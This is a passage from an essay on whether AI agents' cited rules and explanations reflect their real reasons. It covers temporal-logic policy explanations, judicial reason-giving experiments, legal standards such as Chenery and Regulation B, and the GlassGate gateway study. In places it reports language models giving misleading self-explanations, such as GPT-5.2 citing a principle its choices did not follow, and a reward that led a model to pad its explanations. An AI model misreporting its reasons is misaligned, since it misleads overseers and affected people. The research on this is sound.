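Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, provide a better check, because they trained their agents on tasks that they had written in temporal logic. The agents cross a frozen lake with two campsites, *a* and *b*, and several holes. The ice is slippery, and an agent moves in the direction it intends only a third of the time, so even a good policy sometimes ends in a hole. Roy and colleagues therefore attach probabilities to their formulas. For example,

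**P**₍>0.76₎ [**G** ¬hole]

means that the agent avoids the holes forever with a probability above 0.76.

Their tool, PriTL, takes two groups of policies, one desirable and one undesirable, and looks for a formula that tells them apart. It tries short formulas before long ones. For each formula it calculates the exact probability that each policy will satisfy it, and it accepts the formula if the lowest probability in the desirable group exceeds the highest in the undesirable group by more than 0.05. If no simple formula works, it tries combinations. Here are four of the results, without the probabilities:

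| Task of the desirable group | Undesirable group | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Reach *a* and never fall in a hole | Trained only to reach *a* | Never fall in a hole |
| Reach *a*, stay there, and never fall in a hole | Trained to reach *a* and never fall in a hole | A tie between "stay at *a* from some point on" and "keep returning to *a*" |
| Reach *a*, and then *b* | Worse policies for the same task | Reach *b* (smallest sample); reach *a* and reach *b* (larger samples) |
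| Avoid holes until reaching *a* | Worse policies for the same task | Never fall in a hole |

Each formula gives Roy and colleagues what they wanted, a concise description of how two groups of policies differ. But anyone who reads the formulas as the agent's own rules will be misled. The formula in the top row leaves out the errand, because both groups of policies were doing it. The third task has an order that its formula omits, even with the largest sample. The formula in the bottom row treats a restriction that ends at the campsite as permanent, so a reader would think the agent follows a stricter norm than the one it trained on.

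In *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023) object that the formula such methods produce depends strongly on how the examples were generated. Their own method needs access to the policy itself. It searches over formulas that combine a goal with a constraint, F(goal) ∧ G(constraint), much like the shopping robot's two rules. For each candidate formula, it trains a new policy to satisfy the formula, then compares how likely the new and original policies are to choose each action in a sample of states. The search moves to a slightly different formula if that gives a closer match, and stops when no neighboring formula does.

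This uses more information than a recording contains. It can show that the agent has no strong preference in some state, or how it would act in a state it never visited. It also gives a good match a clear meaning: an agent trained to follow the rule would choose much as the original does. But a good match doesn't establish that the original follows the rule. A policy trained on "never leave with unpaid goods" would match the tag-avoiding robot very closely if all the sampled states came from shops with tags.

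In the later paper *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025) criticize existing methods for producing formulas that are long, too loose to be informative, and different each time training is rerun with a new random seed. If two runs give incompatible rules for the same agent, at least one rule is wrong. So they measure consistency between runs, along with conciseness and strictness. They train a network whose parameters are the importance weights in a formula, and prune the smallest weights during training. Their method improves on earlier ones in all three respects without losing accuracy in telling trajectories apart.

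A method could still return the same wrong rule every time. This one also begins by discarding any predicate that behaves alike in the two sets of trajectories it compares, so if neither set includes a theft, theft cannot appear in the explanation. It learns weights for the predicates but fixes the weights of the goal and the constraint at 0.5 each. Whether a shopping robot steals depends on how important the errand is relative to the rule against shoplifting, and the researchers set that balance in advance instead of learning it from the robot.

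### Fidelity

The usual measure of a surrogate rule is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the agent. Suppose the tag-avoiding robot runs 10,000 errands. On 9,900 of them it visits shops with tags, where it never takes anything without paying. On the other 100 it visits market stalls with no tags, and each time it pays for one item and takes another without paying. The rule "never take goods you have not paid for" agrees with the robot on 9,900 errands, so its fidelity is 99%.

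It is also wrong on every errand where it matters which norm the robot has. In general, if a robot follows one norm and the surrogate rule states another, and the two require different actions in a share *d* of cases, the fidelity of the wrong rule is

1 − *d*

The owner can therefore infer from a fidelity of 99% that market stalls are rare, but very little about whether the robot objects to theft. If all the errands had been to shops with tags, the fidelity would have been 100%.

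Rudin objected to imperfect copies because users can't tell which cases the copy gets wrong. In this example the errors all occur on errands to stalls, but random checks may miss them. Someone who inspects 100 errands chosen at random has a 37% chance of seeing no stall (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 300 errands the chance is still 5%. Someone who suspects that the tags matter can check with a single errand to a stall.

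### Many rules fit the same behavior

The main objection to the predictive view is that behavior doesn't determine the rule behind it. Quine's schoolboys illustrate this for grammar. The same problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, since every action is then equally good.

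Ruling out such trivial rewards does not solve the problem. Take any reward *R* and add a term that depends on a number Φ attached to each state:

*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the next one, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because the agent gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, where *s*₀ is the starting state, and it is the same for every trajectory that starts there. *R* and *R*′ therefore rank these trajectories identically, for any choice of Φ. One robot might be rewarded only for completing its errand, while another might also get a bonus for approaching the till and a matching penalty for walking away from it. If both learn perfectly, observing their choices will not reveal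 which robot was trained on which reward.

Defenders of the predictive view can dismiss this case. If two rules lead to the same choices in every possible situation, an owner who believes the wrong one will never make a wrong prediction. The objection has more force when the rules agree only in the situations that someone has recorded, but defenders have a good reply, which is to test the agent in new situations. The rule against theft and the rule about tags agree in shops that tag their goods but disagree at a market stall, where goods have no tags. They also disagree when the robot has paid for a watch but the till failed to switch off its tag, since only the rule against theft lets the robot take the watch home. Well-chosen tests can eliminate candidate rules quickly. If each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten tests are enough to reduce a thousand rules to one.

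A rule can be tested only if someone has thought of it. Sequeira and colleagues could find only rules that their 51 features could express, and an owner who has never noticed the security tags has no reason to send the robot to a stall. Some tests are also unsafe to run. Giving a robot the opportunity to steal is an acceptable test with a watch, but not with a hospital's drug cabinet.

### Testing an explainer in a game

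Tests are easy to run in a simulated world. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use them to check explanations of agents that play Crafter, an open-world game in which players make tools, find diamonds and fight monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and a "pacifist" loses reward for attacking monsters. A language model then answers questions about the agents. It has no part in their decisions, so its answers are post-hoc, and without a check it can easily give a reason that makes sense in the game but has nothing to do with the agent.

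Their method, FAX, lets the language model draft an answer and breaks the draft into separate claims. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The language model can propose a test, such as removing the iron from the game state and running the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. Claims that pass their tests stay in the answer. If a test is inconclusive, the final answer omits the claim or expresses uncertainty about it.

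Kim and colleagues scored the answers on 41 scenarios. For each answer, an evaluating language model wrote five predictions, each pairing a change to the game state with the action the agent should then take if the answer was right. The researchers made the changes, ran the agent, and counted the correct predictions.

| Method | Share of predictions correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
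| Language model with explanation tools, no checks | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, but asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model wrote fluently under every condition, so the quality of the prose didn't show whether the claims were true. The improvement came from running the agent, while asking the model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference.

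FAX's advantage is partly built into the measure, because FAX checks its claims by editing the game state and the evaluator grades them the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions also come from each answer, so an answer that makes a few simple claims may be given easier tests. They also warn that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an answer. Still, more than half of the predictions based on checked explanations were wrong, even though the explainer could edit the game state freely.

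Kim and colleagues also show two of their agents in the same state, choosing the same action, under different learned rules. A general account of why a sensible player would choose that action would apply equally to both. FAX does much more than fit a rule to recorded behavior. It tests what happens when the state changes, which helps show what the agent's choice depends on. That is much closer to what an agent claims when it cites a rule to justify a decision.

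### Predicting language models from their own explanations

The largest test of the predictive view so far has been on language models, because they explain themselves in words and anyone can vary the question. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. The models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and ranged from very small models to the leading ones at the time. Six of the seven question sets came from ordinary tables of data, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. The seventh, Moral Machines, is about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

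For each question, the researchers looked for a case that differed in only a few respects. In the six tabular sets, this was a real case from the same data that differed in at most two features, such as a patient of a different age. Earlier studies often inserted random words or invented variations, some of which made no medical sense. This search gave 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each set. Five other language models then tried to predict how the first model would answer the second question, once knowing only its answer to the first question and once with its explanation as well.

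If *A* is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and *B* the accuracy with it, the measure is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores one third, because it eliminates a third of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions less accurate.

The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers limits how much any explanation could help, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always gave the most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for the actual explanations.

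Results varied a good deal around these averages. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. The figure was around 7% for the leading models. The gain also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to only 6% on Moral Machines. The low gain on Moral Machines counts against rule-citing justifications, since a model is most likely to appeal to a principle when it faces a moral dilemma.

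One of the misleading explanations cites a rule. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The principle still required driving on, since the numbers were still equal, but GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The cited principle fits only GPT-5.2's first choice, while a rule of sparing the women would fit both. A single new situation exposed the problem, but someone had to think of changing the pedestrians' sex, which the explanation did not mention.

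Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case, so it may not offer enough assurance where a single failure would be serious. They add that it does not yet cover models that have a motive to misreport their reasons.

Their most revealing experiment replaces a model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations work by reporting the model's own decision process, the substitute should be much less useful. It was less useful, but not by much:

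| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasize the difference, which is statistically reliable in every model family and suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes, which came from models with no access to the decision, provided about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the predictive value must therefore come from what different models have in common, such as knowing which symptoms point to heart disease. An explanation can help predict behavior without reporting anything about the model that made the decision, just as an honest robot's remark about shoplifting would help an owner predict the tag-avoiding robot in any shop that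 uses tags.

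## The view that a justification should be judged by its reasons and not by its origin

Some people ask for a justification to judge what an agent did, not to predict anything. Suppose a shopkeeper stops the robot at the door to find out whether it has done anything wrong. The robot has paid for the glasses it is carrying and left the watch on the shelf. The shopkeeper can check this against the receipt and the rule against taking unpaid goods. The answer is the same for the planning robot, which weighed that rule, and for the robot that only learned to keep live security tags away from doors.

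One argument for this view is that justifying an action means claiming that it was permitted or required. Whether it was depends on the rules and the facts of the case, which are the same whatever caused the action. So the cause can't make the justification better or worse.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure during a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it fitted what they knew about benzene, and its origin in a daydream was no reason to reject it.

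### An appeals court for algorithms

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, apply this view to automated decisions. They argue that people should accept a decision if good enough reasons favor it, even if nobody can say what produced it. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because trials had shown it worked.

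Their main analogy is with appeals courts. An appeals judge checks whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are legally sound, and doesn't try to find out whether the trial judge is, say, a former prosecutor who tends to favor the police. Similarly, if a judge rules that "navigable waters" in a pollution statute include wetlands, the arguments for that reading are equally persuasive whether or not the judge wanted to protect wetlands.

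Knowing the true cause of a decision also does not make the decision acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent system for allocating donated organs, which weighs all the right factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People who understood this system would trust it less. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and extracted the passages on which its predictions depended. These passages scored well on tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the ones legal experts relied on.

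Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know more than what caused it. Babic and colleagues describe Tom, who needs a kidney and is far down the waiting list. A list of the variables that lowered his score is little use to him, but he can argue about how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how these should count against other patients' claims. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) likewise say in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Henin and Le Métayer define justifications and contestations as counterparts, so that each side can dispute any ground the other gives.

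Some tools fit a simple model around one person's case and present its factors as the reasons for the decision. Babic and colleagues warn that people who later learn such an explanation was unfaithful become disillusioned with the whole system. A justification can't disappoint people in this way if it was never presented as describing what caused the decision.

### People who misreport their own reasons

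Babic and colleagues also point out that the human mind is much like a black box, and psychologists have good evidence for this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a stall where 52 people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

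Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their own reasons from common ideas about why people like things, as an outsider would. Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they swapped explanations between language models and lost only about a tenth of the predictive value.

In a 2006 study by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, people judged harm to be worse if someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, if it involved physical contact, or if it was a means to a goal rather than a side effect. When they defended their judgments, they generally cited action and contact but not the difference between a means and a side effect, although that difference had also guided their judgments.

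These experiments show that people can't always report their true reasons, but we can still expect it of machines that can, such as the planning robot. The experiments also give us little cause to be satisfied with the reasons people offer instead. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so no fact about the knit or the color could have favored one of them, and the shoppers' reasons failed as justifications too. The planning robot had no reason to prefer the glasses to the watch, and it reported a tie.

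### What moved the judges

Judges are a better test because they are trained to give reasons, and their reasons are usually respectable. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers) 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case.

*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) describes the case that the judges were given. A general had supplied an allied army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. He meant to support its overall war effort, not the crimes. The judges had to decide whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime or whether any substantial contribution is enough. Each judge read one of two precedents, which leaned in opposite directions but didn't settle the question. The defendant was either an unsympathetic Serb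 or a sympathetic Croat, and the differences in their nationality, biography and attitude were legally irrelevant.

Judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

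Only judges who would have ruled differently on the other defendant can contribute to that gap. Taken at face value, the gap implies that at least 45% of the judges would have done so, though with so few judges the true figure could be quite different. Nobody can tell from the opinions which judges these were. Since the precedents were inconclusive, a competent judge could write a sound opinion for either outcome. Someone who judged each opinion only by its reasons could approve them all without noticing that likable defendants were doing better.

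It is uncertain how far this generalizes. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy affected their rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, studied 299 judges from seven countries. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated it to be smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant. So it isn't safe to say that judges generally rule by sympathy. The finding that the law had less influence than the opinions suggest is better supported.

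Judges can also leave out a precedent that influenced them. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite ordinary precedents, and in surveys most Chinese judges say that precedent plays a marginal role at most. Liu and colleagues gave 48 Chinese judges the same appeal, adding a third precedent that was directly on point and favored the defendant. Of the judges who read it, 40% upheld the conviction, compared with 86% and 82% of those who read the weak ones. Only ten judges got the strong precedent, but the difference is statistically significant. Most judges also opened the precedent before the statute and spent more time on it, yet only 29% mentioned it in their reasons. Judges in both countries wrote what judges are supposed to write, even though the American judges cited a precedent that had no detectable effect on them and most of the Chinese judges left out one that probably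 did.

A language model has learned from a great deal of such writing. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the American experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the precedent strongly affected its rulings but the defendant did not. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, adds that when they explicitly told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

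| Who decided | What moved the rulings | What the reasons cited |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | The defendant | Precedent, law and policy, never the defendant |
| Chinese judges | A strong precedent, and perhaps the defendant | The precedent in only 29% of cases |
| GPT-4o | The precedent | Legal rules, with sympathy dismissed as irrelevant |

GPT-4o's reasons therefore matched the influences on its rulings better than the judges' reasons did. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) found that 91 students at elite US law schools also ruled according to the law and not their sympathies. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that AI systems learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to what drives judges.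 If so, the reasons in those opinions may be a fairly good account of how the model decides, even though they were a poor account of how the judges did.

The experiment varied two factors, and GPT-4o's reasons were right about both, but this doesn't show that any particular sentence in its opinions describes how it reached a ruling. Posner said "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for its decisions. Researchers have tested models' reports about themselves more directly in other settings.

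### Reasons that take part in the decision

Katz and Zamir (2025) write in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that one purpose of written reasons is to constrain judges' discretion. A judge who has to write down why a defendant is guilty may notice that the main reason is dislike of the defendant.

Experiments with Chinese judges suggest that whether writing reasons reduces bias depends on when the judge writes them and who does the writing. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave judges information that would make them dislike a defendant. The information affected them significantly less if they had to write their reasons before deciding, and a compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect. But delegating the writing, as judges do when a law clerk drafts the opinion, reinforced the bias.

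Writing reasons after a decision also leaves plenty of room to rationalize it. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019), judges who had been improperly influenced interpreted legal standards to suit the result. They also drew different conclusions from the same facts, with some finding that a harm was foreseeable and others denying it. These techniques are hard to spot in a single opinion because each is a normal part of legal reasoning.

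A learned policy with a separate text generator attached is an extreme form of delegation. The generator writes only after the policy has acted, so nothing it writes can improve that decision. Requiring reasons may have little effect even when the same system decides and writes. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in cases where a legal rule leads to an unfair result. Requiring reasons affected the people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Newer models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. But anyone who values written reasons because they discipline the decision has to care whether the reasons came before the decision.

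### Where the law wants the real reason

Babic and colleagues are right about appeals courts, and could have gone further. A US appeals court can uphold a correct result even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason for it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court confirmed this practice for reviewing court decisions but refused to extend it to decisions by government agencies.

The managers of a company bought some of its shares while it was being reorganized. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company because it said court precedents about managers' duties forbade it. The Supreme Court found that the precedents did not forbid the exchange. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's experience with reorganizations supported the order, but the Court replied that the SEC had not based the order on that experience, and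 that an agency's order must be judged by the grounds the agency itself relied on. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time giving its experience as the reason, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

This rule bars a lawyer from supplying a better reason than the one the agency used, which is very close to a post-hoc citation. The Court still enforces the rule. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), it reversed an appeals court that had found legal errors in a banking agency's decision but upheld it anyway.

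*Chenery* concerns the reasons an agency gives for its action, and courts normally accept that those reasons are sincere. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court did not. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that the evidence before him could reasonably support adding the question. But the record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had gone looking for a department to request it. By five votes to four, the Court found that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back, and the government then dropped the question.

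Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. His description was fair, and under the argument from Reichenbach's distinction, nobody should reject a justification on that ground. The majority answered that officials must give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize them, and that scrutinizing a reason made up for the occasion is pointless. It accepted that officials may have undisclosed reasons alongside the stated ones, and it called for inquiry into their state of mind only where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

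Consumer credit law is stricter. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. In the loan example from Tajouri and colleagues, a lender who cited the debt limit would break this rule if debt had played no part in the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues note that the purposes of the legislation, as well as its wording, require accuracy.

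European law has moved in the same direction. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

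### When a sound reason is enough

*Chenery* helps explain why courts sometimes accept any sound reason for a decision and sometimes accept only the actual one. An appeals court can replace a trial judge's bad legal argument with a good one because it can answer the legal question itself. It can't do this when Congress has left a choice to an agency, because it doesn't know what the agency would have chosen if it had relied on different reasons.

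The same test works fairly well for artificial agents. The rule against shoplifting settles whether the robot may leave with an unpaid watch, so the shopkeeper can check its conduct without knowing how it decides. But many orderings of the patients waiting for a kidney are defensible, and a hospital could find a respectable reason for putting Tom almost anywhere in the queue. If something else determined his place, a sound reason found afterwards would hide it, as the judges' opinions hid the effect of the defendant.

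Some rules also restrict the reasons for which someone may act. In the United States, a prosecutor can usually remove a potential juror without giving a reason, but under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the reason may not be race. A prosecutor who faces a serious challenge must offer another reason, and the trial judge then decides whether it is the real one. Under this rule, the cause of an action does bear on whether it was permitted. Babic and colleagues accept a rule of this type when they suggest that Tom's race should never enter into the calculation. Nobody can verify that his race was left out by looking only at the reasons in favor of his place.

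Their treatment of fair procedures raises a similar problem. They allow that a lottery could be an acceptable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but "you lost the lottery" justifies turning someone away only if a lottery was held. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, notices that this has produced a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. Babic and colleagues think the hospital should disclose the switch, even though it could give each patient a sound reason and the patients it has treated may end up racially balanced overall. They also make an exception for bribery, which they mention only in a footnote. Since a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, the reasoning behind that exception is harder to limit to bribery than they suggest.

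None of this defeats their proposal as a standard for whole systems. A public body that uses an opaque model to allocate kidneys should be able to defend the resulting distribution, and even a perfect account of how the model works would not provide that defense. But they think people should do this moral reasoning, and they are skeptical of automating it. Their argument therefore gives little support to an agent that produces its own justifications, one decision at a time.

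The owner deciding whether to send the robot to a market stall, where nothing has a tag, also needs to know the robot's real reason for leaving the watch. A robot whose designers can't tell which rule it acted on could still say "taking the watch would have been stealing", which is true whichever robot says it. "I left the watch because taking it would have been stealing" is true only if the planning robot says it.

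## What must be true for a cited rule to be the reason

People who disagree about justifications often read the word "because" differently in a sentence such as "I left the watch because taking it would have been stealing". An agent that cites a rule for a decision may be claiming any of these things:

1. The rule applied, meaning that the case met its conditions.
2. The rule was sufficient, meaning that it would have produced the decision without help from any other rule.
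3. The rule was necessary, or decisive, meaning that without it, and with all else fixed, the agent would have decided differently.
4. The agent's internal computation ran through the rule.

The planning robot's rule against shoplifting meets all four conditions, which is why the robot's sentence sounds straightforward. But a rule can apply and still be outweighed. When the robot's designers gave theft a weight of 1 and a missing item a weight of 2, the robot stole, even though the rule against shoplifting applied to what it took.

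A rule can also be decisive without being sufficient on its own. Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of 2 for a missing item, 1.5 for a theft and 1.5 for setting off an alarm. Carrying an unpaid watch through the door would incur a penalty of 3 and leaving it behind incurs 2, so the robot leaves it. With only the theft rule or only the alarm rule, the penalty for taking the watch would be 1.5 and the robot would take it, which means the robot left the watch only because both rules applied.

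### A request blocked twice

The opposite case, in which rules are sufficient but not decisive, is common wherever several rules can each forbid something. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, built a simple system of this kind called GlassGate. It is a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, such as one for sending email. It looks at ten facts about each request and checks nine rules in order. The first rule that matches decides the case, and the ninth allows anything that the other eight have not blocked. Two of the blocking rules are:

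- External sharing: block if the content includes personal data, the declared intent is to share it externally, and the destination is not the company's internal domain.
- Repeat offender: block if the session has two prior violations and the request asks for admin-level access.

Suppose an agent with two prior violations asks, with admin-level access, to email personal data to a public website in order to share it. Nothing else about the request breaks a rule. The paper does not discuss this request, but its published rules settle how the four conditions come out:

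| Condition | External sharing | Repeat offender |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | Yes | Yes |
| It was sufficient | Yes | Yes |
| It was decisive | No | No |
| The computation ran through it | Yes | No |

Neither rule was decisive, because the gateway would still have blocked the request under the other one. The gateway used only the external-sharing rule to reach its decision, because it checks that rule earlier and stops at the first match.

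Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. If only a decisive rule can be the reason, the gateway blocked this request for no reason, which can't be right. One solution is to divide responsibility among the rules. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed that a cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the others made the difference, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If we consider only which rules matched and what the gateway decided, each of the two rules gets 1/2, including the one the gateway never checked. A more detailed model could avoid this by including the order of checking, but it would then be a model of the computation.

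Dividing a score among factors can also mislead the person who receives the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give when refusing credit. The procedure takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's score, divides it among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together, while a late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the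 figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

Sufficiency has a precise version that avoids dividing credit. A set of facts about a request is sufficient if every possible request that shares those facts gets the same decision. It is a minimal sufficient reason if, in addition, no smaller set contained in it is sufficient. The request above has two:

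- personal data, intent to share externally, public destination
- two prior violations, admin-level access

Both are minimal, even though one is longer, because neither contains a fact that it could do without.

Arunkumar and colleagues describe another case that looks much worse for the agent, which tries to email login credentials to a public website. The message also contains personal data, the session has no authorization and two prior violations, and the declared intent is "destructive". But the minimal sufficient reason for the block is only that the tool is email, the destination is public, and the content includes credentials. The gateway's rule about destructive intent covers only tools that can change or delete data, and its rule about prior violations covers only admin-level access. An audit log that listed destructive intent as the reason for the block would therefore be wrong,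 even though it would sound convincing.

A simple procedure called the deletion algorithm finds such a reason. It starts with all ten facts and removes them one at a time. If the remaining facts still force the decision, the removed fact stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. Here the algorithm keeps the tool, drops the access level, keeps the destination, drops the personal data, keeps the credentials, and drops the rest.

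When a request has several minimal sufficient reasons, the algorithm's answer depends on the order in which it tries dropping facts. For the request that two rules block, it returns the repeat-offender facts if it tries dropping the personal data first, and the external-sharing facts if it tries dropping the access level first. It can therefore give a correct minimal sufficient reason that belongs to a rule the gateway never reached. Of all possible GlassGate requests, 52% have more than one minimal sufficient reason.

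### Can a language model find them?

GlassGate allows only 124,416 different requests, so a computer can list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision. That gave Arunkumar and colleagues an exact answer key, which studies of explanation rarely have. They showed language models a request and the decision but never the rules. In each of thirty turns, a model could submit an altered request to see what the gateway would do, or ask whether a set of facts was sufficient.

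Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact minimal sufficient reason in 58% of 120 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite managed only 16%, although 94% of its answers were sufficient, because it typically cited about two facts too many. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to remove any fact that the decision didn't need. This raised Haiku to 75% and Flash-Lite to 43%, so part of the problem was that the models had not tried to shorten their answers. (Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, mostly because it often replied in the wrong format. When it did give a proper answer, it was exact 92% of the time.)

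The researchers also trained a small four-billion-parameter model on 2,000 demonstrations of the deletion algorithm. It reached 92% on GlassGate. On three public policies it had never seen, 94% of its answers were still sufficient, but only 48% were exact. Haiku, with the added sentence, got the same 47 cases all right. The small model had learned a routine of about ten checks, one for each GlassGate fact, and it made ten checks even on a policy with only three facts. So a high score on a familiar set of rules is weak evidence that a model can find the reasons for decisions under another set.

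Another of their experiments suggests that rewarding explanations for being sufficient can encourage padding. They trained a small model with a reward that weighted sufficiency and coverage more heavily than exactness. The reward rose slightly while exact answers fell from 58% to 33% and the number of surplus facts grew from 0.5 to 2. Adding a fact to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient, so padding didn't lower the sufficiency score. An agent trained to justify itself under such a reward would have a similar incentive to cite every rule that might be relevant.

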